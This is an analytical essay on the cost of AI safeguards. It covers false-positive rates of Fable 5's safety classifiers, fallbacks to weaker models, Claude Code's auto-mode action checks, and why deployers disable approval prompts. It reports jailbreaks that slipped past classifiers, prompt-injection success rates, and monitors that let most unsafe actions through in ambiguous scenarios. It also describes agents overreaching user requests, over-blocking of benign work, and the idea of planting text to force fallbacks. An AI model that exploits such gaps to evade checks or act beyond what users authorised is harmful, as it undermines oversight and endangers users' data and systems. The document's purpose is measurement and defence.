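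Nobody can calculate a rate from complaints, since people rarely report the requests that work. Famulare's case does show that blocks affected some customers far more than others, because Famulare had a fallback in nearly every session while the average was under 5%. The user's own words may not be the cause. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. Famulare had ruled out files and tool calls, but something else in the context, such as a stored note about disease research, might explain the flag.

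An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |

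The headline false positive rate is 36%, but it depends on which subjects were tested. A biology exam would have given 100% and a mathematics exam zero. One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test's write-up calls it striking that high-school biology had more false positives than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, the four-question gap could be chance.

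These blocks were deliberate. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic says it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". So in the same week, the same model had an average rate of under 5% and a rate close to 100% in biology.

Benchmark results show the same pattern. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The second method lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond's science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A chemist relying on the overall index would have greatly underestimated the effect of refusals on science questions.

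Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* makes a commercial version of this argument: on a platform for advanced work, which users a safeguard affects matters more than how many. This is plainly right for anyone buying access for a single team.

### Legitimate work that doesn't count as a false positive

Cyber defenders ran into a further problem with published rates, which is that the provider decides what counts as a mistake. When Anthropic explained its cybersecurity classifiers in more detail, it sorted requests into four groups:

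- **Prohibited use,** such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use,** such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and developing exploits. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do this every day, but it means to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
- **Low-risk dual use,** such as scanning publicly accessible systems, or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them.
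- **Benign use,** such as debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and responding to an attack. Blocks here are errors.

Suppose a security team sends 100 legitimate requests, of which 50 are benign, 30 low-risk and 20 high-risk. The classifier blocks 2 of the benign requests, 15 of the low-risk ones and all 20 of the high-risk ones, so the team loses 37% of its requests. A provider that counts only mistakes in the benign group would report a false positive rate of 4%, because it meant to block the high-risk requests and knowingly accepted blocking the 15 low-risk ones.

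Something like this seems to have happened in biology. Anthropic's August post describes false positives as classifiers firing on "out-of-scope content", and drug design is in scope, so blocking it wouldn't count as a false positive. As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but also advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. The two statements are consistent, but a drug designer who read only the first would be misled. Because Anthropic considers errors in these categories rare, it charges users for requests that the classifiers block before any output, which it doesn't do for cybersecurity.

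Some of the blocks on defenders were errors even by Anthropic's definition. The practitioner in SecurityBrief found that legitimate prompts caused fallbacks much more often than 5% of the time. The triggers included "impact analysis" and "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw. Asking about known flaws and patching them are both on Anthropic's benign list. SC Media also wrote that security researchers' public reports appeared to confirm false positives on benign tasks. None of these accounts gives a count, so they establish that the problem existed but not its size. The classifiers blocked no computer security questions in the exam test, which suggests that they reacted more to practical work than to textbook knowledge.

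A better classifier can reduce errors on the benign list, but it can do little for penetration testers. Their requests look the same as an attacker's, and the classifier has no access to the contract that makes them legitimate. Anthropic therefore also runs verification programmes, in which organisations that do security or life-science work can apply for looser safeguards.

### Why Anthropic blocked so much

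Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that this safety margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a safeguard. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the point where a classifier would normally trigger, so if that point is set well within the range of harmless requests, they don't reach anything dangerous.

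The company's example is a method Amazon researchers found for making Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so it concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguard, and the US government took the report seriously enough to impose export controls, which led the company to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. But the reasoning is sound, and a narrower margin would have left less room for error.

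Anthropic says that in biology, work on treatments is hard to tell from work that could cause harm. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 was little worse off than under a delay, because Opus 4.8 was the best generally available Claude model the day before the release.

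The measured effect of the safeguards therefore depends heavily on the baseline. They took away nearly all of the new model's ability in biology when compared with Mythos 5, but almost nothing when compared with no release at all, provided that the fallback worked. The fallback didn't always work for agents, and a run that changes models halfway can do worse than one that uses the weaker model throughout.

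### How the rate moved after launch

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but would also flag more benign requests in routine coding and debugging.

Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested the model before and after:

| Test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
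| APEX-SWE: connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE: diagnosing faults from monitoring data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents: professional tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

This is close to a proper comparison of two versions of a safeguard, since Anthropic described the classifier as the change and Mercor blames the added safeguards for the lost points. Something else could also have changed, but the results fit the warning about debugging, which Anthropic itself lists as benign work. The agent that diagnoses faults lost more than a quarter of its successes, while the agents in the other two tests lost little or nothing.

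But in the next revision, in August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on rules that set out benign uses in detail, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Health questions, coursework and much clinical work now reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still mostly fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. The 85% is also an average, so a medical student who used to get twenty fallbacks a week may now get none while a virologist still gets all twenty.

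Anthropic also said that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, two more months of work could have prevented most of the biology fallbacks at launch. That supports the company's decision to start with broad safeguards only if it later narrows them, which it has so far done faster in biology than in cybersecurity.

Other models have since gained similar restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers like Fable 5's, and falls back to Opus 5, because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5. A deployer that upgrades to a better model can therefore see fallbacks on work that never caused them before. A published rate needs a date and a model version because settings change. Anthropic has changed the settings behind the launch figure of under 5% several times.

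### What a flag does to a run with nobody watching

A person in a chat who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question. An unattended agent can't, and what happens to it depends on how the deployer connects to the model:

- **In Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code,** the weaker model takes over by default and stays in place for the rest of the conversation. If a flag comes at step 10 of 200, Opus does 95% of the work. Switching back may not help, because the material that caused the flag is still in the conversation.
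- **With automatic switching turned off,** the conversation pauses until someone edits the message or picks another model. Overnight, that means the run has stopped.
- **Through the programming interface (API),** there is no fallback unless the developer sets one up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the request is refused with a reason attached. The refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded, so software that looks only for error codes could mistake a refusal for a finished answer.

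In the exam test, which ran Claude Code from a script, each block returned an error message about a policy violation. According to the test's write-up, a single such error can halt the whole session when one agent delegates work to others.

Agents also read much more than people type, so a document can trigger a flag, such as the laboratory supplier's invoice that lists chemicals. An attacker could presumably plant such text, as with the filter PromptGuard2, to get the agent's work handed to a weaker model.

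Fallbacks were common in tests of long tasks. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below the unguarded Mythos 5, so Opus evidently finished many of those tasks.

The loss was larger on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that includes a lot of science. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The fallback to Opus 4.8 is a more likely cause of this gap than a difference in task difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks in the first group and 24.0% of all tasks, so the second group was no harder, at least for that model.

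The testers also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. That doesn't fit its overall pass rate of 22.0%, which implies that only about 15% of tasks involved a fallback. One of the figures is wrong, or the 35% is a share of something else.

Leaving refused tasks out of a comparison hides how much refusals lower a model's score. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared the two models on 917 tasks and found Fable 5 ahead by 92.9 points to 92.0. It had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If each refusal counted as zero, Fable 5's average would drop to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would be ahead unless it did very badly on those 26 tasks.

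A deployer can avoid these mistakes by recording which model produced each step. Claude Code logs a switch between models as a separate event, not in the answer, so the deployer has to look for it. The results should then list which tasks Fable 5 completed alone, which it completed with a fallback, and which ended in a refusal, and include Opus 4.8's score on the same tasks. Outsiders can't measure all the capability lost to the safeguards this way, because they have no access to Fable 5 without them, but they can find out whether Fable 5 is worth its higher price for their own work.

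### 19.8% and 0.4% for the same safeguard

Anthropic reported that auto mode, the action check in Claude Code, blocks 0.4% of benign actions. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and ETH Zurich measured a rate about fifty times higher, 19.8%, with a test called AmPermBench. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises their work.

The researchers wrote 128 scenarios around four maintenance jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. The scenarios varied in how precisely the request named its target, how much an action could affect, and how risky the setting was. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus classified each action as safe or unsafe, and people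 checked the classifications.

| Safe actions | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 | 22 | 19.8% |
| The 69 that the classifier checked | 22 | 31.9% |
| The 65 in low-risk settings | 6 | 9.2% |
| The 46 in high-risk settings | 16 | 34.8% |

The top two rows come from the same 22 mistakes. The rate rises by more than half when the count leaves out file edits, which auto mode allows without a check. Even the lowest rate in the table is more than twenty times Anthropic's figure.

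Both measurements can still be right, because they sample different work. Anthropic used its employees' real tool calls, most of which were presumably routine, whereas every AmPermBench scenario was chosen to be hard. Suppose auto mode wrongly blocks 19.8% of ambiguous benign actions and no others. Its overall false-refusal rate would then be 0.4% if about one benign action in fifty were ambiguous, which is plausible for ordinary programming.

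Which actions count as benign is also less clear in AmPermBench. When a user hasn't made clear which branches to delete, a careful deployer might want the agent to stop, even if the judge considers the deletion safe. But in the same test, auto mode also let through 115 of the 142 actions that the judge considered unsafe, including 51 file edits that the classifier never saw. So in ambiguous situations, it both blocked safe actions and allowed unsafe ones much more often than Anthropic's figures would suggest.

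For a deployer, the share of ambiguous work matters more than either rate. If blocks are independent, a run with five safe actions that change something has about a 2% chance of at least one false block at the 0.4% rate, and about a two-thirds chance at the 19.8% rate. An agent that writes code to a clear specification probably has a rate near 0.4%, while one that cleans up shared servers overnight on a one-line instruction may be near 19.8%.

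## Why deployers switch safeguards off

A coding agent's user can end false blocks at once by turning the safeguard off, and many users do. The best data come from Claude Code in mid-2026, when by default it still asked the user before running commands or changing files. When it announced auto mode as the new default that August, Anthropic reported that:

- Users approved 97% of permission prompts.
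- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether.
- 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five points every five weeks.

The 25% figure is the clearest measure of how many people switch the safeguard off. The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it includes both people who once let a harmless command through and people who never see a prompt.

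The approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive reviewer would also approve most of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though plans may also be wrong more often.

Many allow rules effectively switch the check off. About 5% of users let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad.

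The security company UpGuard (2026) found the same habit on a smaller scale when it examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, 14.5% let it run any Python program, and only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who publish them may be less careful than most.

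All these figures date from before the default changed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode, so the share of sessions that bypass all checks may have fallen since.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic bases its case for changing the default largely on its study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

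Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so having a person review the commands it allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers did worse as sessions grew longer, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. But the testers had little to lose, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could destroy a month of their own work.

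Anthropic was promoting the automated classifier, and the study measures only its benefit. It counts the dangerous commands that people and the classifier stopped, but not the safe commands they blocked. Willison agreed that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

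The tasks probably explain much of the gap. Yan's session was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had reason to stay alert. A developer who sees one bad command among dozens of routine ones is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

Yan's participants also refused about 6% of the actions that the user's tasks required, or roughly two refusals for every three people. Human approval therefore makes the agent less able to complete tasks, in addition to taking time.

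Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). This difference may reflect who adopts auto mode, since developers who were already productive, or whose work suits agents, have the most to gain from fewer interruptions. Even a fair comparison with manual approval would not show how much auto mode hinders an agent compared with running it without checks.

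The same problem affects a comparison of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Other coding agents

Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, behave much like users of Claude Code. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports one week of data from Kiro's command-line version. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, users approved 97.1% of the requests, and 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted in advance. Giri and Raina were also announcing an automated check, so they too had a reason to show that manual approval fails.

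At Kiro's rate, an agent would interrupt its user about 16 times during a task with 100 tool calls. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), GitHub Copilot's agent stopped nine times in one test and 13 times in another on its default setting.

OpenAI observed the same workarounds among users of Codex. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, or write rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself in "yolo" mode without asking.

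Academic researchers have no product to sell, but their studies rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reading the code afterwards is no substitute for reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

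Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the reason. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

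*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions from the start, complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

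Some of these users lose files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed in 80 of them. According to the paper, users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to an accident, because people don't report the sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

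### The deployer's decision

Turning a safeguard off can be a reasonable choice for a deployer even when it is a bad one for everyone affected. For an average task, let

- $p$ be the probability that the unguarded agent causes a serious harm,
- $H$ the size of that harm in dollars,
- $d$ the share of such harms that the safeguard prevents,
- $s$ the share of the harm that the deployer bears,
- $c$ the capability cost, as a share of all tasks, and
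- $V$ the value of a completed task.

The deployer gains by keeping the safeguard if

$$s\,d\,p\,H > c\,V$$

The left side is the harm that the safeguard spares the deployer, and the right side is the value of the work it loses.

Suppose a completed task is worth $50, and one task in 1,000 causes $5,000 of harm without a safeguard, for an expected harm of $5 per task. A safeguard that prevents 89% of that harm saves $4.45 per task, but a deployer that bears only half of the harm saves just $2.23. The developer advertises that the safeguard loses one task in 100, but it actually loses eight, which costs the deployer $4 per task, more than the deployer saves.

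| | Value of lost work per task | Deployer's net gain if it bears half the harm | Net gain if it bears all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised loss of 1 point | $0.50 | $1.73 | $3.95 |
| Real loss of 8 points | $4.00 | −$1.78 | $0.45 |

If the advertised figure were correct, the deployer should install the safeguard. At the real figure, the deployer saves $1.78 per task by removing the safeguard, but other people suffer an extra $2.23 of expected harm, for a combined net loss of 45 cents. If the deployer had to bear all the harm, it would keep the safeguard despite the 8-point loss.

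With these numbers, a deployer that bears half the harm can tolerate a loss of about 4.5 points. To tolerate 8 points, it would have to bear about 90% of the harm. Liability rules, contracts and insurance can therefore determine whether a deployer keeps a safeguard on, even if the safeguard's error rate doesn't change.

The share $s$ can also be low for the person who chooses the settings inside a company. An engineer deals with every interruption, while a leak mostly harms the employer and its customers. Vorwerck describes this split at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, where engineers hated approving prompts but skipping them was too great a security and legal risk for the company to allow. An employer can settle such a conflict by choosing the settings centrally, as the healthcare company Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

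#### How much the safeguard prevents

The 89% in this example is the classifier's score on the clearly dangerous commands in the tester study. In AmPermBench's deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode stopped only 27 of 142 unsafe actions, or 19%. If $d$ is 19%, the deployer's benefit falls to about 48 cents, less than even the advertised loss. A deployer therefore needs an accurate estimate of protection as much as one of lost work.

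$p$ depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections on several agents. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with all checks bypassed, and none succeeded with auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. The testers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, which probably affects the comparison between companies.

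On these figures, an automated check adds little protection against prompt injection for a model that already resists it, though it may still catch the agent's own mistakes. If $p$ in the example fell to one task in 10,000, the deployer's benefit would be 22 cents, and a 1-point loss would outweigh it. A safeguard worth keeping last year may not be worth keeping after an upgrade, unless the deployer also gives the more capable agent more dangerous work.

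#### Why people give up on approval prompts

For human approval, the employee's time belongs on the right side of the formula. If a task has 16 prompts and each takes five seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour, the prompts cost $1.33. If people stop 13.6% of harms, as Anthropic's testers did, the deployer's benefit is 34 cents and the prompts aren't worth answering. If they stop 59.6%, as Yan's participants did, the benefit is $1.49 and the prompts are barely worth answering, before counting any legitimate actions that people refuse.

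Anyone who answers dozens of routine prompts a day is probably closer to the first case. So users who turn the prompts off may be choosing sensibly between two poor options, at least when no automated check is available.

The losses in the formula are also easier to see than the harms prevented. Over 1,000 tasks, the 8-point loss means 80 more failed tasks, which somebody has to notice and redo. Without the safeguard, the same 1,000 tasks would cause one serious harm on average, but if the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that they would cause none. More than a third of deployers who removed the safeguard would therefore see 80 more finished tasks and no serious harm, and could easily conclude that it was never needed.

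### What an optimistic measurement adds

The data link friction to disabling safeguards. Users who grew tired of prompts turned them off, and didn't need a misleading error rate to do so. Most of the evidence is about interruptions rather than failed tasks, and much of it comes from companies that sell the replacement for manual approval. An experiment that randomly varied the number of prompts would provide much stronger evidence.

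The further claim that deployers switch safeguards off because someone underestimated the cost is an inference. Direct evidence would require records of what deployers expected, what they lost, and why they removed the safeguard. A safeguard that costs too much will be unpopular even if its developer reports the cost accurately, but an estimate that is too low can make the problem worse in several ways.

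**The deployer may choose the wrong safeguard.** Suppose a competitor to the safeguard in the table prevents 80% of harms, and its vendor accurately reports a loss of 3 points. Its net benefit to the deployer is 50 cents per task. The deployer instead picks the safeguard in the table, because the advertised figures imply a net benefit of $1.73 per task. The deployer then loses $1.78 per task and removes the safeguard. With accurate figures for both, the deployer would have bought the competing safeguard and had reason to keep it.

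**The firm planned for too few failures.** A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a month and expects 1% to fail needs enough staff to redo ten. If 80 fail, the staff are overwhelmed and the work is late. If the firm had known the failure rate beforehand, it could have hired more people, started with a smaller project, or decided not to use the agent. Once customers are waiting, the safeguard is the quickest thing to change.

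**Deployers switch off the whole safeguard instead of only the costly part.** Suppose one rule, which blocks uploads to unrecognised servers, accounts for six of the eight points, and the safeguard would still prevent 75% of harms without it. Dropping only that rule would leave the deployer 88 cents better off per task than having no safeguard. A deployer who knows only that the advertised 1% was wrong can't discover this.

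The design of current products makes this third outcome more likely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that in commercial agents, the only alternative to asking the user is often a language model that reviews actions, and the user may have little or no control over it. Claude Code also has a bypass mode with no reviewer. Finer controls exist. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduces Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but adds that this protects users only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

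An optimistic measurement can also keep a poor safeguard in place. If an agent skips part of its work without reporting it, or a weaker model takes over and nobody checks the log, the deployer may keep believing the advertised figure for years.

Overstating a safeguard's cost leads more directly to deployers disabling it. In the invoice example, a firm that looked only at raw success might have removed a safeguard that had increased its safe payments. Accurate measurement doesn't always support keeping a safeguard, but it would prevent both mistakes.

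### Who gains from a low figure

A paper that presents a new safeguard looks better if the safeguard stops most attacks and loses almost no work. The researchers also choose the benchmark, the baseline and which average goes in the abstract. The average in StepGuard's abstract, for example, left out the benchmark with the largest loss. Even honest researchers will publish losses that are too low if they keep working on a safeguard until the benchmark shows a small loss, and then stop.

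The same researchers benefit when competing safeguards seem to have large drawbacks, and they have less reason to spend a week installing a rival's system properly. A safeguard's drawbacks may therefore be understated in its developers' own paper and overstated in other researchers' papers. This could partly explain why CaMeL did much worse when other researchers tested it, although its developers' choice of tasks could also explain the gap.

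Vendors have a more obvious interest, and they tend to publish numbers that appear to measure how much a safeguard reduces capability but don't. Trębacz and colleagues judge their reviewer's usability by its 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved. If users approve almost everything without reading it, the 0.9% that the reviewer did not approve will include both good catches and mistakes. Giri and Raina report that Kiro's reviewer blocked under 1% of the actions it examined at Amazon, but they don't report how many of those blocks were wrong or how many tasks failed as a result.

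Commercial pressure also encourages accurate measurement. A company that sells an agent loses customers if its safeguard ruins their work, so it has good reason to find out how much the safeguard really hurts the agent's performance, whatever it publishes. Anthropic has also released unflattering figures, including the 17% of real dangerous actions that auto mode's classifier missed in the company's own tests. Developers have the least incentive to be accurate about a safeguard they don't run themselves, because somebody else discovers the losses.

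### Competition, and checks for the few dangerous actions

A more pessimistic argument is that competition puts firms that accept any safety tax at a disadvantage, however accurately people measure it. Suppose two firms use agents to process invoices, and each attempt costs $10. The unguarded agent finishes 90 of 100 invoices and the guarded one finishes 82, so a finished invoice costs $11.11 without the safeguard and $12.20 with it. Customers can compare the prices but not the risk of a disaster, so the careful firm loses business until it drops the safeguard or closes.

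Deployers can avoid a safeguard even when they can't switch it off. The customers who complained about Fable 5's classifiers, for example, could take their work to another company's model.

The argument is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders. If deployers were liable for all of it, a firm without safeguards would eventually pay for its accidents, and a safeguard worth more than it costs would be a competitive advantage. Even then, a small firm might undercut its rivals for years before its first accident, then go bankrupt without paying for the damage.

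The usual reply is that a deployer doesn't have to apply a costly check to everything. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, such as reading a file or running a test. If a check costs 100 times as much as an ordinary action but applies to only one action in 1,000, it adds just 10% to the total. In general, the added cost is

$$\text{overhead} = q\,m$$

where $q$ is the share of actions checked and $m$ is the cost of a check relative to an action. With $q = 0.001$ and $m = 100$, the overhead is 0.1. The 100-fold budget could pay for several independent reviews by a stronger model, or for a specialist's time.

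The reply holds only if deployers can limit the checks to so few actions. In the snapshot from OpenAI, 7.2% of Codex's actions left the sandbox and needed a review. If each review used 100 times the resources of an action, the overhead would be 720%. To keep the overhead at 10%, each review could use only about 1.4 times the resources of an action. Amazon's reviewer examined around 30% of Kiro's actions. Both companies can review this many actions only because each review uses few resources.

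Combining cheap and expensive checks gets closer to the target. OpenAI's reviewer denied seven actions in 10,000, so giving every denial a second review at 100 times the cost of an action would add only 7% to the total cost of the actions. The second review would restore legitimate actions that the first had blocked, but it wouldn't catch dangerous actions that the first had approved. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent may take actions inside the sandbox that never reach their reviewer.

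A safeguard that adds little expense can still make an agent fail many tasks, because the loss depends on the share of tasks that contain a dangerous action. An agent that pays invoices makes one payment in every run. If a check wrongly blocks 8% of payments and the agent can't recover, the agent fails 8% of its tasks, even though the check examines only one action in six. The reply works best for agents that take dangerous actions in few of their tasks, such as a programming agent that acts on the live system once a week.

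Some users already save their attention for riskier actions. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who usually runs auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Having fewer decisions to make may not help people make better ones. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among those who saw every prompt. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the participants who set rules saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", and Yan assigned some of them to the group without randomising.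 Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers of safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

For dangerous actions, changing what the person reviews may help more than reducing the number of approval prompts. A firm could let its agent prepare payments all day without the power to send them, then have an employee check a single list of 50 payments against the purchase orders. The employee would make one decision with the evidence at hand instead of 50 quick ones, and a mistaken rejection would delay a payment until someone corrected it rather than end the agent's run. Companies already organise human work this way when they give only a few people access to the bank account.
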